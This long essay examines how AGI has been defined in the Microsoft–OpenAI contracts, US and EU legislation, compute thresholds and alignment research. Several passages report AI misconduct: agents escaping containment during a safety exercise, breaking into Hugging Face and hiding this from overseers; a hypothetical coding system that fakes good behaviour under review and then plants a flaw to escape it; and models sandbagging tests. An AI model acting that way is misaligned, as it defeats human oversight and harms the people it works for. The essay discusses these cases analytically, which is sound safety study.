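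The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it repeats the charter's definition of AGI but changes "highly autonomous systems" to "a highly autonomous system". The change might have mattered in a dispute, because a dozen specialised products could together outdo people at most paid work even if none did so alone.

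Fortune (2024) quotes a page on which OpenAI explained that "the board determines when we've attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences did not extend to such a system. Only OpenAI could therefore declare AGI, and it stood to gain from doing so, because a declaration would let it withhold its most valuable technology from its largest investor. Microsoft would keep its access until the board made that declaration.

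Microsoft had accepted this condition because its executives did not expect it to apply. According to The Information, they had few reservations in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. In its charter, OpenAI treated AGI as something it might build. The vague condition may have made the deal easier to sign, since Microsoft could see it as a harmless concession and OpenAI could see it as an essential protection.

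The AGI clause stopped looking harmless as the models improved. Nolan (2025) writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one impressive model. OpenAI could benefit from the clause without making the declaration, because the possibility gave it bargaining power.

### The hundred-billion-dollar test

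Microsoft and OpenAI made another agreement in 2023 and did not publish it. In December 2024 The Information reported that this agreement had a financial test for AGI, in a passage that Willison quotes. Under the test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

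The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's cap on investor returns. It was roughly the amount needed to pay the earliest investors their full capped return. The term made commercial sense because Microsoft would keep its access until the technology could repay everything Microsoft was owed, and OpenAI could no longer end the arrangement by citing a model's capabilities alone.

An earnings threshold of $100 billion makes little sense as a test of general intelligence. A company could reach it with narrow software that is very good at placing advertisements. Another could build a system that met every other definition of AGI, but lose money on it and fail the test because electricity or computing power was expensive or a competitor charged less.

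The test was also less exact than it sounds, because it reportedly depended on a system's ability to generate the profits rather than on profits already made. Somebody would have had to estimate what a new model could earn, over how many years and at what prices. It is unclear from the published accounts of the agreement who would make that estimate.

The public also did not know about the test for over a year. The page that Fortune quoted in July 2024 still described the board as the judge of AGI, and the quoted passage did not mention profits. Anyone who relied on it would have misunderstood what AGI meant in OpenAI's most important contract.

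### The expert panel

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). This addressed Microsoft's main complaint, that OpenAI could decide alone, and Nolan calls it a win for Microsoft.

The new terms also made it matter less whether the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until the end of 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last only until AGI.

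OpenAI therefore still had good reasons to want AGI declared, because it could then stop the payments and keep its newest methods to itself. Microsoft mostly benefited if AGI was not declared, but a declaration would have lifted one restriction on it. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, but limited the computing power it could use if it relied on OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI.

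The companies had now given the decision to an expert panel without publishing the criterion it would use. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised them for giving no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no indication of who would sit on it. The companies later referred to a definition in the contract, so one did exist, but outsiders could not read it. If it resembled the 2019 wording, the experts would have had to decide what counts as "most" economically valuable work with no more guidance than the board had.

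A panel can still be useful in that position. Companies often let an arbitrator settle a dispute because they need a final answer more than a perfect one. But informed people disagreed so widely about AGI that the choice of panel would have largely determined the answer. A panel of people who, like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, thought that AGI already existed could have approved a declaration at once, while a panel of psychologists who insisted that AGI must have long-term memory might have refused for years.

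The panel's role was also limited to checking a declaration by OpenAI. This was a reasonable way to protect Microsoft from a false declaration, but it was poorly suited to finding out whether AGI had arrived, because under the announced terms neither Microsoft nor the experts could begin the process. If OpenAI had built AGI and decided not to declare it, the payments would have continued.

The chief executives of both companies had already belittled the milestone. The Decoder recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella described companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March 2025 OpenAI had written that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder finds it ironic that the companies then made large sums depend on a single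 declaration of AGI. This is less contradictory than The Decoder suggests, because people who believe in gradual progress may still need a contract to change on a particular day, although they do need a way to tell when that day has come.

### Reaffirmed in February, gone by April

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new funding, including up to $50 billion from Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", as does the process for determining whether it has been achieved. OpenAI still had to declare AGI, the panel still had to verify the declaration, and each side had the same interests as before. The companies did not publish the definition.

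Amazon's contract with OpenAI has no confirmed AGI condition, though early reporting suggested it might have one. While the terms were still under negotiation, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), citing The Information, reported that $35 billion of the money might depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock-market listing. According to GeekWire, the final filings confirm that a listing can oblige Amazon to pay, but the other milestone is redacted. Altman told CNBC that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire takes as a sign that the milestone is something else. However, Altman was ruling out deals that end at AGI, whereas the reported condition would have released a payment.

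Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause from their agreement. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. It can also sell all its products through any cloud provider.

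The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect. Brockman confirmed this to a reporter in September.

| Version | Who decided | Criterion | A yes favoured | A no favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI, which could withhold the new system | Microsoft, which kept its access |
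| 2023, as reported | Apparently still OpenAI | Ability to earn about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI, once its systems could repay early investors | Microsoft, which kept its access |
| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | A definition the companies did not publish | OpenAI, which could stop sharing revenue and research methods | Microsoft, which kept receiving both |
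| April 2026 | Nobody | Fixed dates and a cap on payments | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In April, OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by building AGI, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. The cap on payments partly replaces the old profit test by limiting how much Microsoft can collect. It is a better limit because it counts dollars OpenAI has paid, so nobody has to estimate what a model might earn.

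Dates work well for deciding when payments stop, but they do not serve the original clause's other purpose, which was to let a nonprofit board withhold an extremely powerful system from a commercial partner. If OpenAI builds such a system in 2029, Microsoft's licence will cover it. The companies had largely abandoned this protection by October 2025, when they extended the licence to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase their announcement did not define. They replaced AGI with something easier to check for commercial purposes, but did not adopt a clearer condition for safety.

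### No verdict from the courts

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, might have produced the first judicial opinion on some of this. He alleged that OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure by becoming a for-profit company. In May 2026, the jury found that he had sued after the three-year time limit, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict contains no finding about AGI.

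The trial did bring out evidence about a different kind of safeguard. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony by Kolter that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, without having to decide whether the model is AGI. The details of the two delays are not public, so it is hard to say how much they achieved.

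### What is left of the charter

On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, OpenAI published *Our principles*, a statement by its chief executive (Altman, 2026). *Our principles* uses the term AGI twice, whereas the shorter charter uses it twelve times. Word counts are a crude measure, and Altman still gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The more important change is that he leaves out the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival project and assist it, as Desmarais (2026) also noticed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*.

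The closest thing to it is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could be valuable and might even involve a pause. But companies can collaborate on safety research while still competing for customers, and Altman does not commit OpenAI to collaborating.

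The two documents also present the future differently. The charter describes a race with a finishing line, in which it might be best for the second-placed team to join the first. Altman writes about society adapting to "each successive level of AI capability", and his main fear is that a handful of companies will hold all the power. Helping one leading project to finish would concentrate power further, so the charter's promise to do so is hard to reconcile with the new principles. Altman doesn't mention omitting the promise or give this as a reason.

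OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise either. The charter is still on its website, as the agreement with California requires. The agreement also requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission, but it does not list charter amendments among the changes that need notice. OpenAI therefore has two public statements of principle, and only the older one, the charter, contains the promise.

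OpenAI's mission has more legal force than Brockman's phrase "spiritual concept" suggests, because it is in the certificate of incorporation and directors must put it first on questions of safety. They can work towards it without knowing when AGI arrives. But the promise to assist a rival depends on timing, because it applies only to a project that comes close to AGI "before we do". If OpenAI's directors decided that Astra was AGI, no rival could get there first, and the promise would lapse without anyone revoking it.

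## Can a law or treaty turn on AGI or superintelligence?

OpenAI and Microsoft could get rid of a troublesome definition of AGI by signing a new contract. A legislature can't change a definition as easily, and its laws bind people who never agreed to the wording. Several recent bills in the US Congress nonetheless mention AGI or superintelligence, and one would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for building a superintelligent system.

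### What a legal definition needs

The legal researcher Jonas Schuett set out the requirements for a legal definition in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023). It should cover what lawmakers want to regulate and little else. It should also be precise, easy to understand, practical for officials to apply, and able to survive changes in the technology. Schuett found that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" failed the most important of these requirements. He advised lawmakers to start with the risk they want to reduce, identify the features of a system that cause it, and define those features.

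People should be able to find out whether they are within the law, as they can with the drink-driving limit. This matters a great deal for AI, because a developer needs to know whether a model is legal before spending large sums on training it. A law or treaty also needs someone with the authority to decide doubtful cases, and someone who can revise the definition when it stops working.

LawAI uses the term "governance misspecification" for laws in which a proxy diverges from the lawmakers' real concern, as happened with the 1990s limits on computer exports. The problem is difficult to avoid with a new technology because nobody knows enough early on to choose good terms, and by the time people do, the bad ones may be hard to remove.

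Leaving a term undefined doesn't solve the problem, because courts in many countries give undefined words their ordinary meaning, as the US Supreme Court did with the word "vegetables". A judge looking for the ordinary meaning of AGI would find that some people use it for GPT-4 and others for a machine with a soul.

### Bills that ask for a study

The US defence act for fiscal 2026 provides for an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" at the Pentagon but leaves AGI undefined. An earlier bill for almost the same committee, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), introduced by Senator Mike Rounds, called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The bill defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems. Congress left this definition out of the act.

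Little was lost by dropping the word "potential", because a system might have the potential to match people years before it did so, and officials would have argued about when that potential began. In the enacted version, the U.S. Congress asks for a policy on systems more advanced than any that exist, so the committee can't leave out a powerful new system by deciding that it isn't quite AGI.

The provision has a more ordinary weakness. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and need only meet once a quarter and report by 31 January 2027. On 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up, no public document showed whether it existed, though it may, since the Pentagon has no duty to announce it. Even with a better definition of AGI, whether the committee achieves anything would depend on how seriously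 a few busy officials take it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The characteristics are that it can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, that it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and that it may be able to change or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

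This definition is more careful than most, but no developer's duties depend on it. The Department of Energy would study whether AI systems could become superintelligent and, if that seemed likely, draw up options for Congress, including nationalisation. Anyone who develops a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over information on request, which could include the model itself. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day.

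The bill forbids developers to release a model unless they participate in the tests, but it doesn't require them to pass, so a company whose model alarmed the testers could still release it legally. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to gather evidence before setting rules, and a vague concept does little harm in a list of things to investigate.

### Proposals for a ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. A system would qualify as superintelligence if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also qualify if it were capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".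 The penalties include prison sentences and, for a company that broke the ban, a "corporate death penalty".

The first test is much easier to meet than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because it covers a system that only *matches* people, which most writers would call AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as banning AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains". Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also uses "exceeds". Someone who read only these reports would think the bill banned a machine that nobody has built. Under the sponsors' own wording, however, anyone who rates GPT-6 Astra as Competent on Google DeepMind's grid could argue that the ban would already cover it.

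Hawley and Blumenthal use nearly the same phrase about matching people, but under their definition a system must also meet two other conditions. Sanders and Casar make matching people sufficient by itself and replace "most" domains with "a broad range". The bill with the heavier penalties therefore has the looser definition, when it should have the stricter one.

The second test is closer to what worries the sponsors, but nobody can run it directly. A regulator would have to infer from lesser abilities whether a system could disempower humanity. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Officials could test for these much more easily, although "deceive humans", taken literally, would cover a poker program that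 bluffs.

The bill is unlikely to pass the present Congress, according to Cappelletti, but the idea has spread. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill has the same aim. A public statement signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". These phrases can describe a political position, but a law that used them would need someone to decide what counts as a consensus. A U.S. Senate (2026) draft bill quotes the statement but doesn't attempt this. It would instead stop the construction of AI data centres, which inspectors can easily see.

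Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has tried to define more precisely which systems should be off limits. He classifies systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on alternatives in his book *Keep The Future Human*, gives examples of systems with only one of these features. An auction bot is autonomous but performs only one task. A small language model is general but not very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, was extremely capable at that one game. Aguirre argues that systems with two of the features need careful management, and that only those with all three, which he equates with full AGI and superintelligence, should not be built.

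The scheme has an advantage over a definition based on human level alone because it explains the supposed danger. A brilliant system that only answers questions leaves the decisions to people, as does a narrow system that people can easily supervise. A law based on the scheme could leave most useful AI alone.

But autonomy is hard to regulate in a model because it depends partly on what people do with the model later. A customer can take a language model that only answers questions and, within hours, turn it into an agent by adding software that lets it send emails and run programs. All three features are also matters of degree, so the law would need three thresholds, while a simple definition of AGI needs one. Aguirre proposes a firmer requirement for autonomous systems, which is that their makers guarantee limits on what the systems can do. He defines a guarantee as a number for the probability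 of failure and a reason to believe it, which engineers already provide for other dangerous machines. He relies on caps on computing power to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

Draft treaties take the same approach. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a draft international agreement to prevent it. The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than today's leading models take. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored. Inspectors would count chips and check what they were being used for, without having to decide whether a model was superintelligent.

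### What enacted laws use

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI for being general, but not for reaching human level. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All providers of such models have some duties, such as keeping technical documentation. The most capable models are classed as general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

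A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as models improve, and because it compares models with each other rather than with people, nobody has to decide what a well-educated adult can do. The drawback is that a model can be among the most advanced without being dangerous, and one that was dangerous two years ago is no less dangerous because better ones have appeared.

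The standard would be hard to apply on its own, so the Act adds a threshold for training compute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the category, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. This arrangement meets most of Schuett's requirements, because developers can check in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, everyone knows who decides, and the threshold can change.

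California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is stricter about changes, as a new definition from the Department of Energy would need a joint resolution of Congress.

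| Text | Status | Part played by AGI or superintelligence | What puts duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1535 | Law | Topic of a policy and a report | Nothing |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Proposed | Topic of a study | 10²⁶ operations |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposed | Triggers a ban | Superintelligence, its "precursors" and advanced AI |
| EU AI Act | Law | None | General-purpose AI, with more duties for systemic risk |
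| California and New York acts | Law | None | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |

When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, nobody's legal duties changed in the United States or the European Union. If OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train its Astra model, California's rules already applied to it, whatever Brockman said. The American government had reviewed the model before release, but Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that this review is voluntary and expressly does not amount to clearance. The European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

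An official who wanted to act on the claim would first have had to choose a definition of AGI. According to Constantin, OpenAI defines it as systems that are generally smarter than humans, but the company's charter compares the systems with people doing paid work.

### Computing power as a proxy

Nobody thinks that arithmetic is dangerous. Legislators count operations because models trained with more of them have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate the number before training starts. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly

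operations = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. A model with 300 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It would be above the European line and below the Californian one.

An outsider can also estimate compute from the hardware. If 100,000 chips each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A company can't easily hide a building with that many chips, which is a large part of why measuring compute appeals to treaty drafters.

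The proxy gets worse as training methods improve. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. California's law would then no longer cover it, and the European presumption would only barely apply. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability with far less training.

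Performance can also change after training. Changing only the harness made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and no threshold on training operations could have detected this effect.

In a footnote to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that such thresholds give developers an incentive to stay just below them, and that outsiders often can't verify the figures because companies keep them secret. They would use computing power only as a supplement to other measures.

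A count of training operations seems a reasonable way to decide which developers have to test their models and show someone the results, but a poor way to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. The EU AI Act uses it mostly for the first purpose, and lets both the provider and the Commission argue that the number is misleading. Errors in this proxy would be far more serious under a ban, because a developer just above the threshold would lose the right to build the model at all.

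### Does AGI tell policymakers what to do?

The concept of AGI could still be useful to governments outside statutes, for instance in deciding what to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues report one piece of evidence on this from wargames held in 2024, which asked participants to give advice as if an AGI crisis were under way. Although the participants were trying to plan for the same event, their recommendations "varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI" and on how much time they thought they had.

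The finding is suggestive, but Sarma and colleagues give it only one sentence and no figures. It also combines two influences that are hard to separate, because a person with a demanding definition will usually expect AGI later and so think there is more time. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Officials who planned for "AGI" without choosing between these milestones could be planning for dates 69 years apart.

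In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no definition would make AGI a useful milestone. A useful milestone has to be visible when it happens and have consequences soon afterwards, as the first nuclear explosion was and did. If AGI means an ability that appears in a laboratory, its effects will come later, as companies slowly reorganise their work around it. If AGI means a transformed economy, people will recognise it only in retrospect. Either way, an announcement that AGI has been achieved gives a government no particular reason to act immediately.

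The history of electricity supports them. According to Sarma and colleagues, American factories became much more productive only two to four decades after adopting electric power. A minister of labour would have learned very little from an announcement that electricity had arrived. Software spreads faster than wiring, though, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

The argument is also weaker for safety than for jobs, because a system can do harm before anyone adopts it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. But this doesn't show that AGI is a useful milestone, since the break-in would have been just as serious if everyone had agreed that the agents fell short of AGI.

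Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a broader objection in his paper *The Myth of AGI*. He thinks the concept rests on three mistaken beliefs: that a machine can have a truly general intelligence, that it will develop goals and a wish to survive as people do, and that greater intelligence would give it unlimited power over the physical world and human institutions. He argues that governments that accept these beliefs will try to control an imaginary all-powerful machine and neglect the specific uses of computing that cause problems now.

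Mueller's third point is a useful corrective, because a clever plan still needs money, equipment and people's cooperation. His second is less convincing as a reason for governments to relax. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to finish an assignment and hid what they were doing from the people in charge, and none of this required a wish to survive. A regulator can take such behaviour seriously without believing in AGI, so Mueller's argument weakens the case for the concept more than the case for the worry people use it to express.

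Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, gives examples of the distraction Mueller has in mind. One is the hope that AGI will tell us how to solve climate change, which some people use to justify using more energy now. Another is an interview with Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, in which the description of AGI shifted from doing almost anything a person can do at a computer to exceeding human abilities "in some cases". Salvaggio says a calculator might meet a later description from the same interview. But people speak loosely in interviews, and showing that this looseness led to worse policy would take evidence from actual decisions.

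### Vague standards and early bans

Lawyers may find much of this criticism too demanding. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, has forbidden contracts "in restraint of trade" since 1890 without defining the phrase, and people go to prison for breaking it. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), defendants argued that they couldn't have known in advance whether they were breaking the law. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, observing that a person's fate under the law often depends on judging a matter of degree correctly.

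This has limits. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the same court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had repeatedly tried and failed to say consistently which crimes those were. A law that threatened engineers with 20 years in prison for building a system that matched human performance "across a broad range" of tasks would invite the same challenge.

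A vague standard is much easier to follow when an authorised body can interpret it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would send their plans to the new department before developing a system and would need its approval before release. A developer unsure whether a model would count as superintelligent could ask the department. The department would also decide many cases, so later applicants could learn from its early rulings, whereas the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have ruled on AGI only once. The European Commission already has a similar role in deciding which models pose systemic risk.

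But an authority needs some idea of what it is looking for. Competition officials can ask whether a contract raises prices. Officials told to look for superintelligence would have to choose whether to consider a system's breadth, its autonomy or its ability to resist control, and they could reasonably disagree. They would do better if the legislature told them which harm to prevent, as Schuett advises.

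The other reply, from Miotti (2026) in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, is that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". If superintelligence could disempower humanity, a law that waited for proof would come too late, and requiring an exact test of the harm would in effect rule out any law. This is a good argument against expecting too much precision.

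In 1995 governments agreed a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. They could do this because they knew what the weapon would be for, and an inspector can usually tell a laser built to blind soldiers from one built to measure distance. AI developers, however, train a larger model and then discover what it can do. The same kind of training might produce a better translator or a system that disempowers humanity, even though the developers didn't set out to build such a system.

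An early ban on superintelligence therefore has to forbid something people can recognise beforehand, such as a very large training run. It will stop some harmless models and may miss a dangerous one that is cheap to train. Lawmakers who accept these errors can still put superintelligence in the law's statement of purpose, where the term needn't be exact. The stated purpose would give the authority a reason to lower the limit on training size if small models turned out to be able to evade human control, or to raise it if very large ones proved easy to control.

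## Does alignment research need the concept of AGI?

Many alignment researchers describe their work as AGI safety, which suggests that the work depends on a system reaching some general level of ability. One way to check is to delete "AGI" from their arguments and see what is lost, as Ian Hacking did with the term "natural kind".

Some alignment researchers were already working largely without the concept of AGI by 2017. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) compares several groups' research agendas, including one from Berkeley in which "the connection to AGI has all but vanished". The Berkeley researchers still worked on some of the same problems as groups that wrote about AGI, such as how to make a system robust against inputs designed to fool it.

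### The level of AGI in DeepMind's plan

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), its plan for preventing AI from severely harming humanity. The plan assumes a system at the fourth level of the company's grid, "Exceptional AGI", which is at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

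They choose this level only "for illustrative purposes". Different harms require different abilities, so they don't think anyone can name one level at which the risks begin. They use the level mainly to decide what to plan for now. Their plan covers chatbots, agents, systems with concepts that people don't easily understand, and AI that does AI research in roughly the way people do. They leave planning for superintelligence and "goal drift" until later. In goal drift, a system reasons its way to new concepts while it is running, and its goals change as a result.

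Even the decision to postpone work on goal drift depends on a narrower ability than AGI. Shah and colleagues postponed it partly because the models of early 2025 were poor at learning new things while running. They cited François Chollet's ARC puzzles as a test of that ability and advised researchers to keep monitoring it. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on those puzzles, although AI systems still struggled with Epoch AI's board-game test in July 2026. Astra's results weaken one reason for postponing the work, and researchers can see this without deciding whether Astra is AGI.

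The plan sorts risks by who, if anyone, intends the harm. In misuse, the user intends it, and in misalignment, the AI does, knowingly acting against its developer's intentions. The plan mostly does not address mistakes or structural risks, such as a gradual loss of human control, in which nobody intends the harm. Shah and colleagues say that all four kinds apply to AI in general.

Shah and colleagues' first defence against misalignment is "amplified oversight", using AI to help people judge an AI's work. For example, one copy of a model might show a human judge the flaws in another copy's answer. People need this help whenever a system understands the task better than they do. Shah and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, whose moves a human overseer may be unable to assess. AlphaGo can only play Go, so the need for amplified oversight comes from a system's advantage over people in one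 field, not from general ability.

### The same argument without AGI

Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. In one of their examples, developers reward a coding system whenever its changes to a program go live, so it learns to aim for that rather than for good code. While people review its work closely, it mostly writes code that they will accept. Once they give it more access and less supervision, it slips in a flaw that lets it make further changes without review.

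The coding system can do this without knowing any law or medicine, but it needs three narrower properties. It has to plan far enough ahead to accept careful work now in exchange for freedom later. It has to recognise when it is being tested, so it knows when to behave. And it has to pursue the same goal across settings, because otherwise the goal it had during the reviews wouldn't affect what it did afterwards.

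Removing any one of these traits weakens the deception. A system with a bad goal but no long-range planning would pursue that goal at the first opportunity, giving reviewers a better chance of catching it. A system that couldn't recognise a test would behave as badly in tests as in use. A system whose goals changed with the setting might do harm in one setting but couldn't carry out a plan that spanned several.

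Shah and colleagues use a similar list to describe how a developer might argue that a model is safe. The developer could show that the model can't understand its own situation, can't work out that hiding its goals would help it, or can't act subtly enough to escape notice. Testers then don't have to think of every way the model might cause harm. But models will probably acquire these abilities before they can do severe damage, so developers can't rely on this argument for long. By early 2025, some models well short of the level that the plan assumes had already done badly on purpose in simple tests when they had a reason to, and some had remarked that they were being tested.

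Breadth still matters to the argument in two ways. First, a deceptive system could do more harm if it had a broader range of abilities. A system that can only write code might do serious damage through software, but taking lasting power from people would probably also require persuasion, money and control of physical equipment. Second, broader use creates more opportunities for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. A system that people use for everything will meet more new situations than a coding tool, and its developers can't train it on all of them. Both are reasons to worry more as systems become broader, but neither suggests that the 99th percentile is a special threshold.

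### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues go further and argue that the concept does harm. They describe six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals, and say that talk of AGI makes each one worse. They are writing about AI research as a whole, so some of the traps matter more to alignment than others.

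The first trap is an illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides disagreement about what people are trying to do. Alignment researchers can fall into it, since two teams working on "AGI safety" may have quite different systems in mind. They can reduce the confusion by saying which system they mean, as Shah and colleagues do, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves credit Google DeepMind's grid with bringing such disagreements into the open. But Frisch's experience with the word "theory" suggests that some readers will ignore the definition.

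They call the second trap "supercharging bad science". When a goal is vague, almost any result can count as progress, and researchers can present a lucky finding as confirming a hypothesis they never stated. They may also mistake a weak proxy for a human faculty, such as when they credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to their wider visual context. Alignment researchers run the same risk with words like "deception". But in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Blili-Hamelin said that every problem under this heading exists independently of AGI, and that the term's vagueness makes them much worse. That may be true, but to show how much worse, someone would have to compare research that has AGI as its stated aim with research that does not.

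The third trap is treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices. Calling something intelligent, like calling someone healthy, partly expresses a view about which abilities are desirable. This matters for alignment because a system that faithfully carries out its developer's intentions could still be terrible for everyone else. Alignment researchers can fairly reply that people with very different values can all want an AI not to deceive its overseers. Dropping the concept of AGI also wouldn't remove the question of whose intentions should count, since it arises for ordinary chatbots too.

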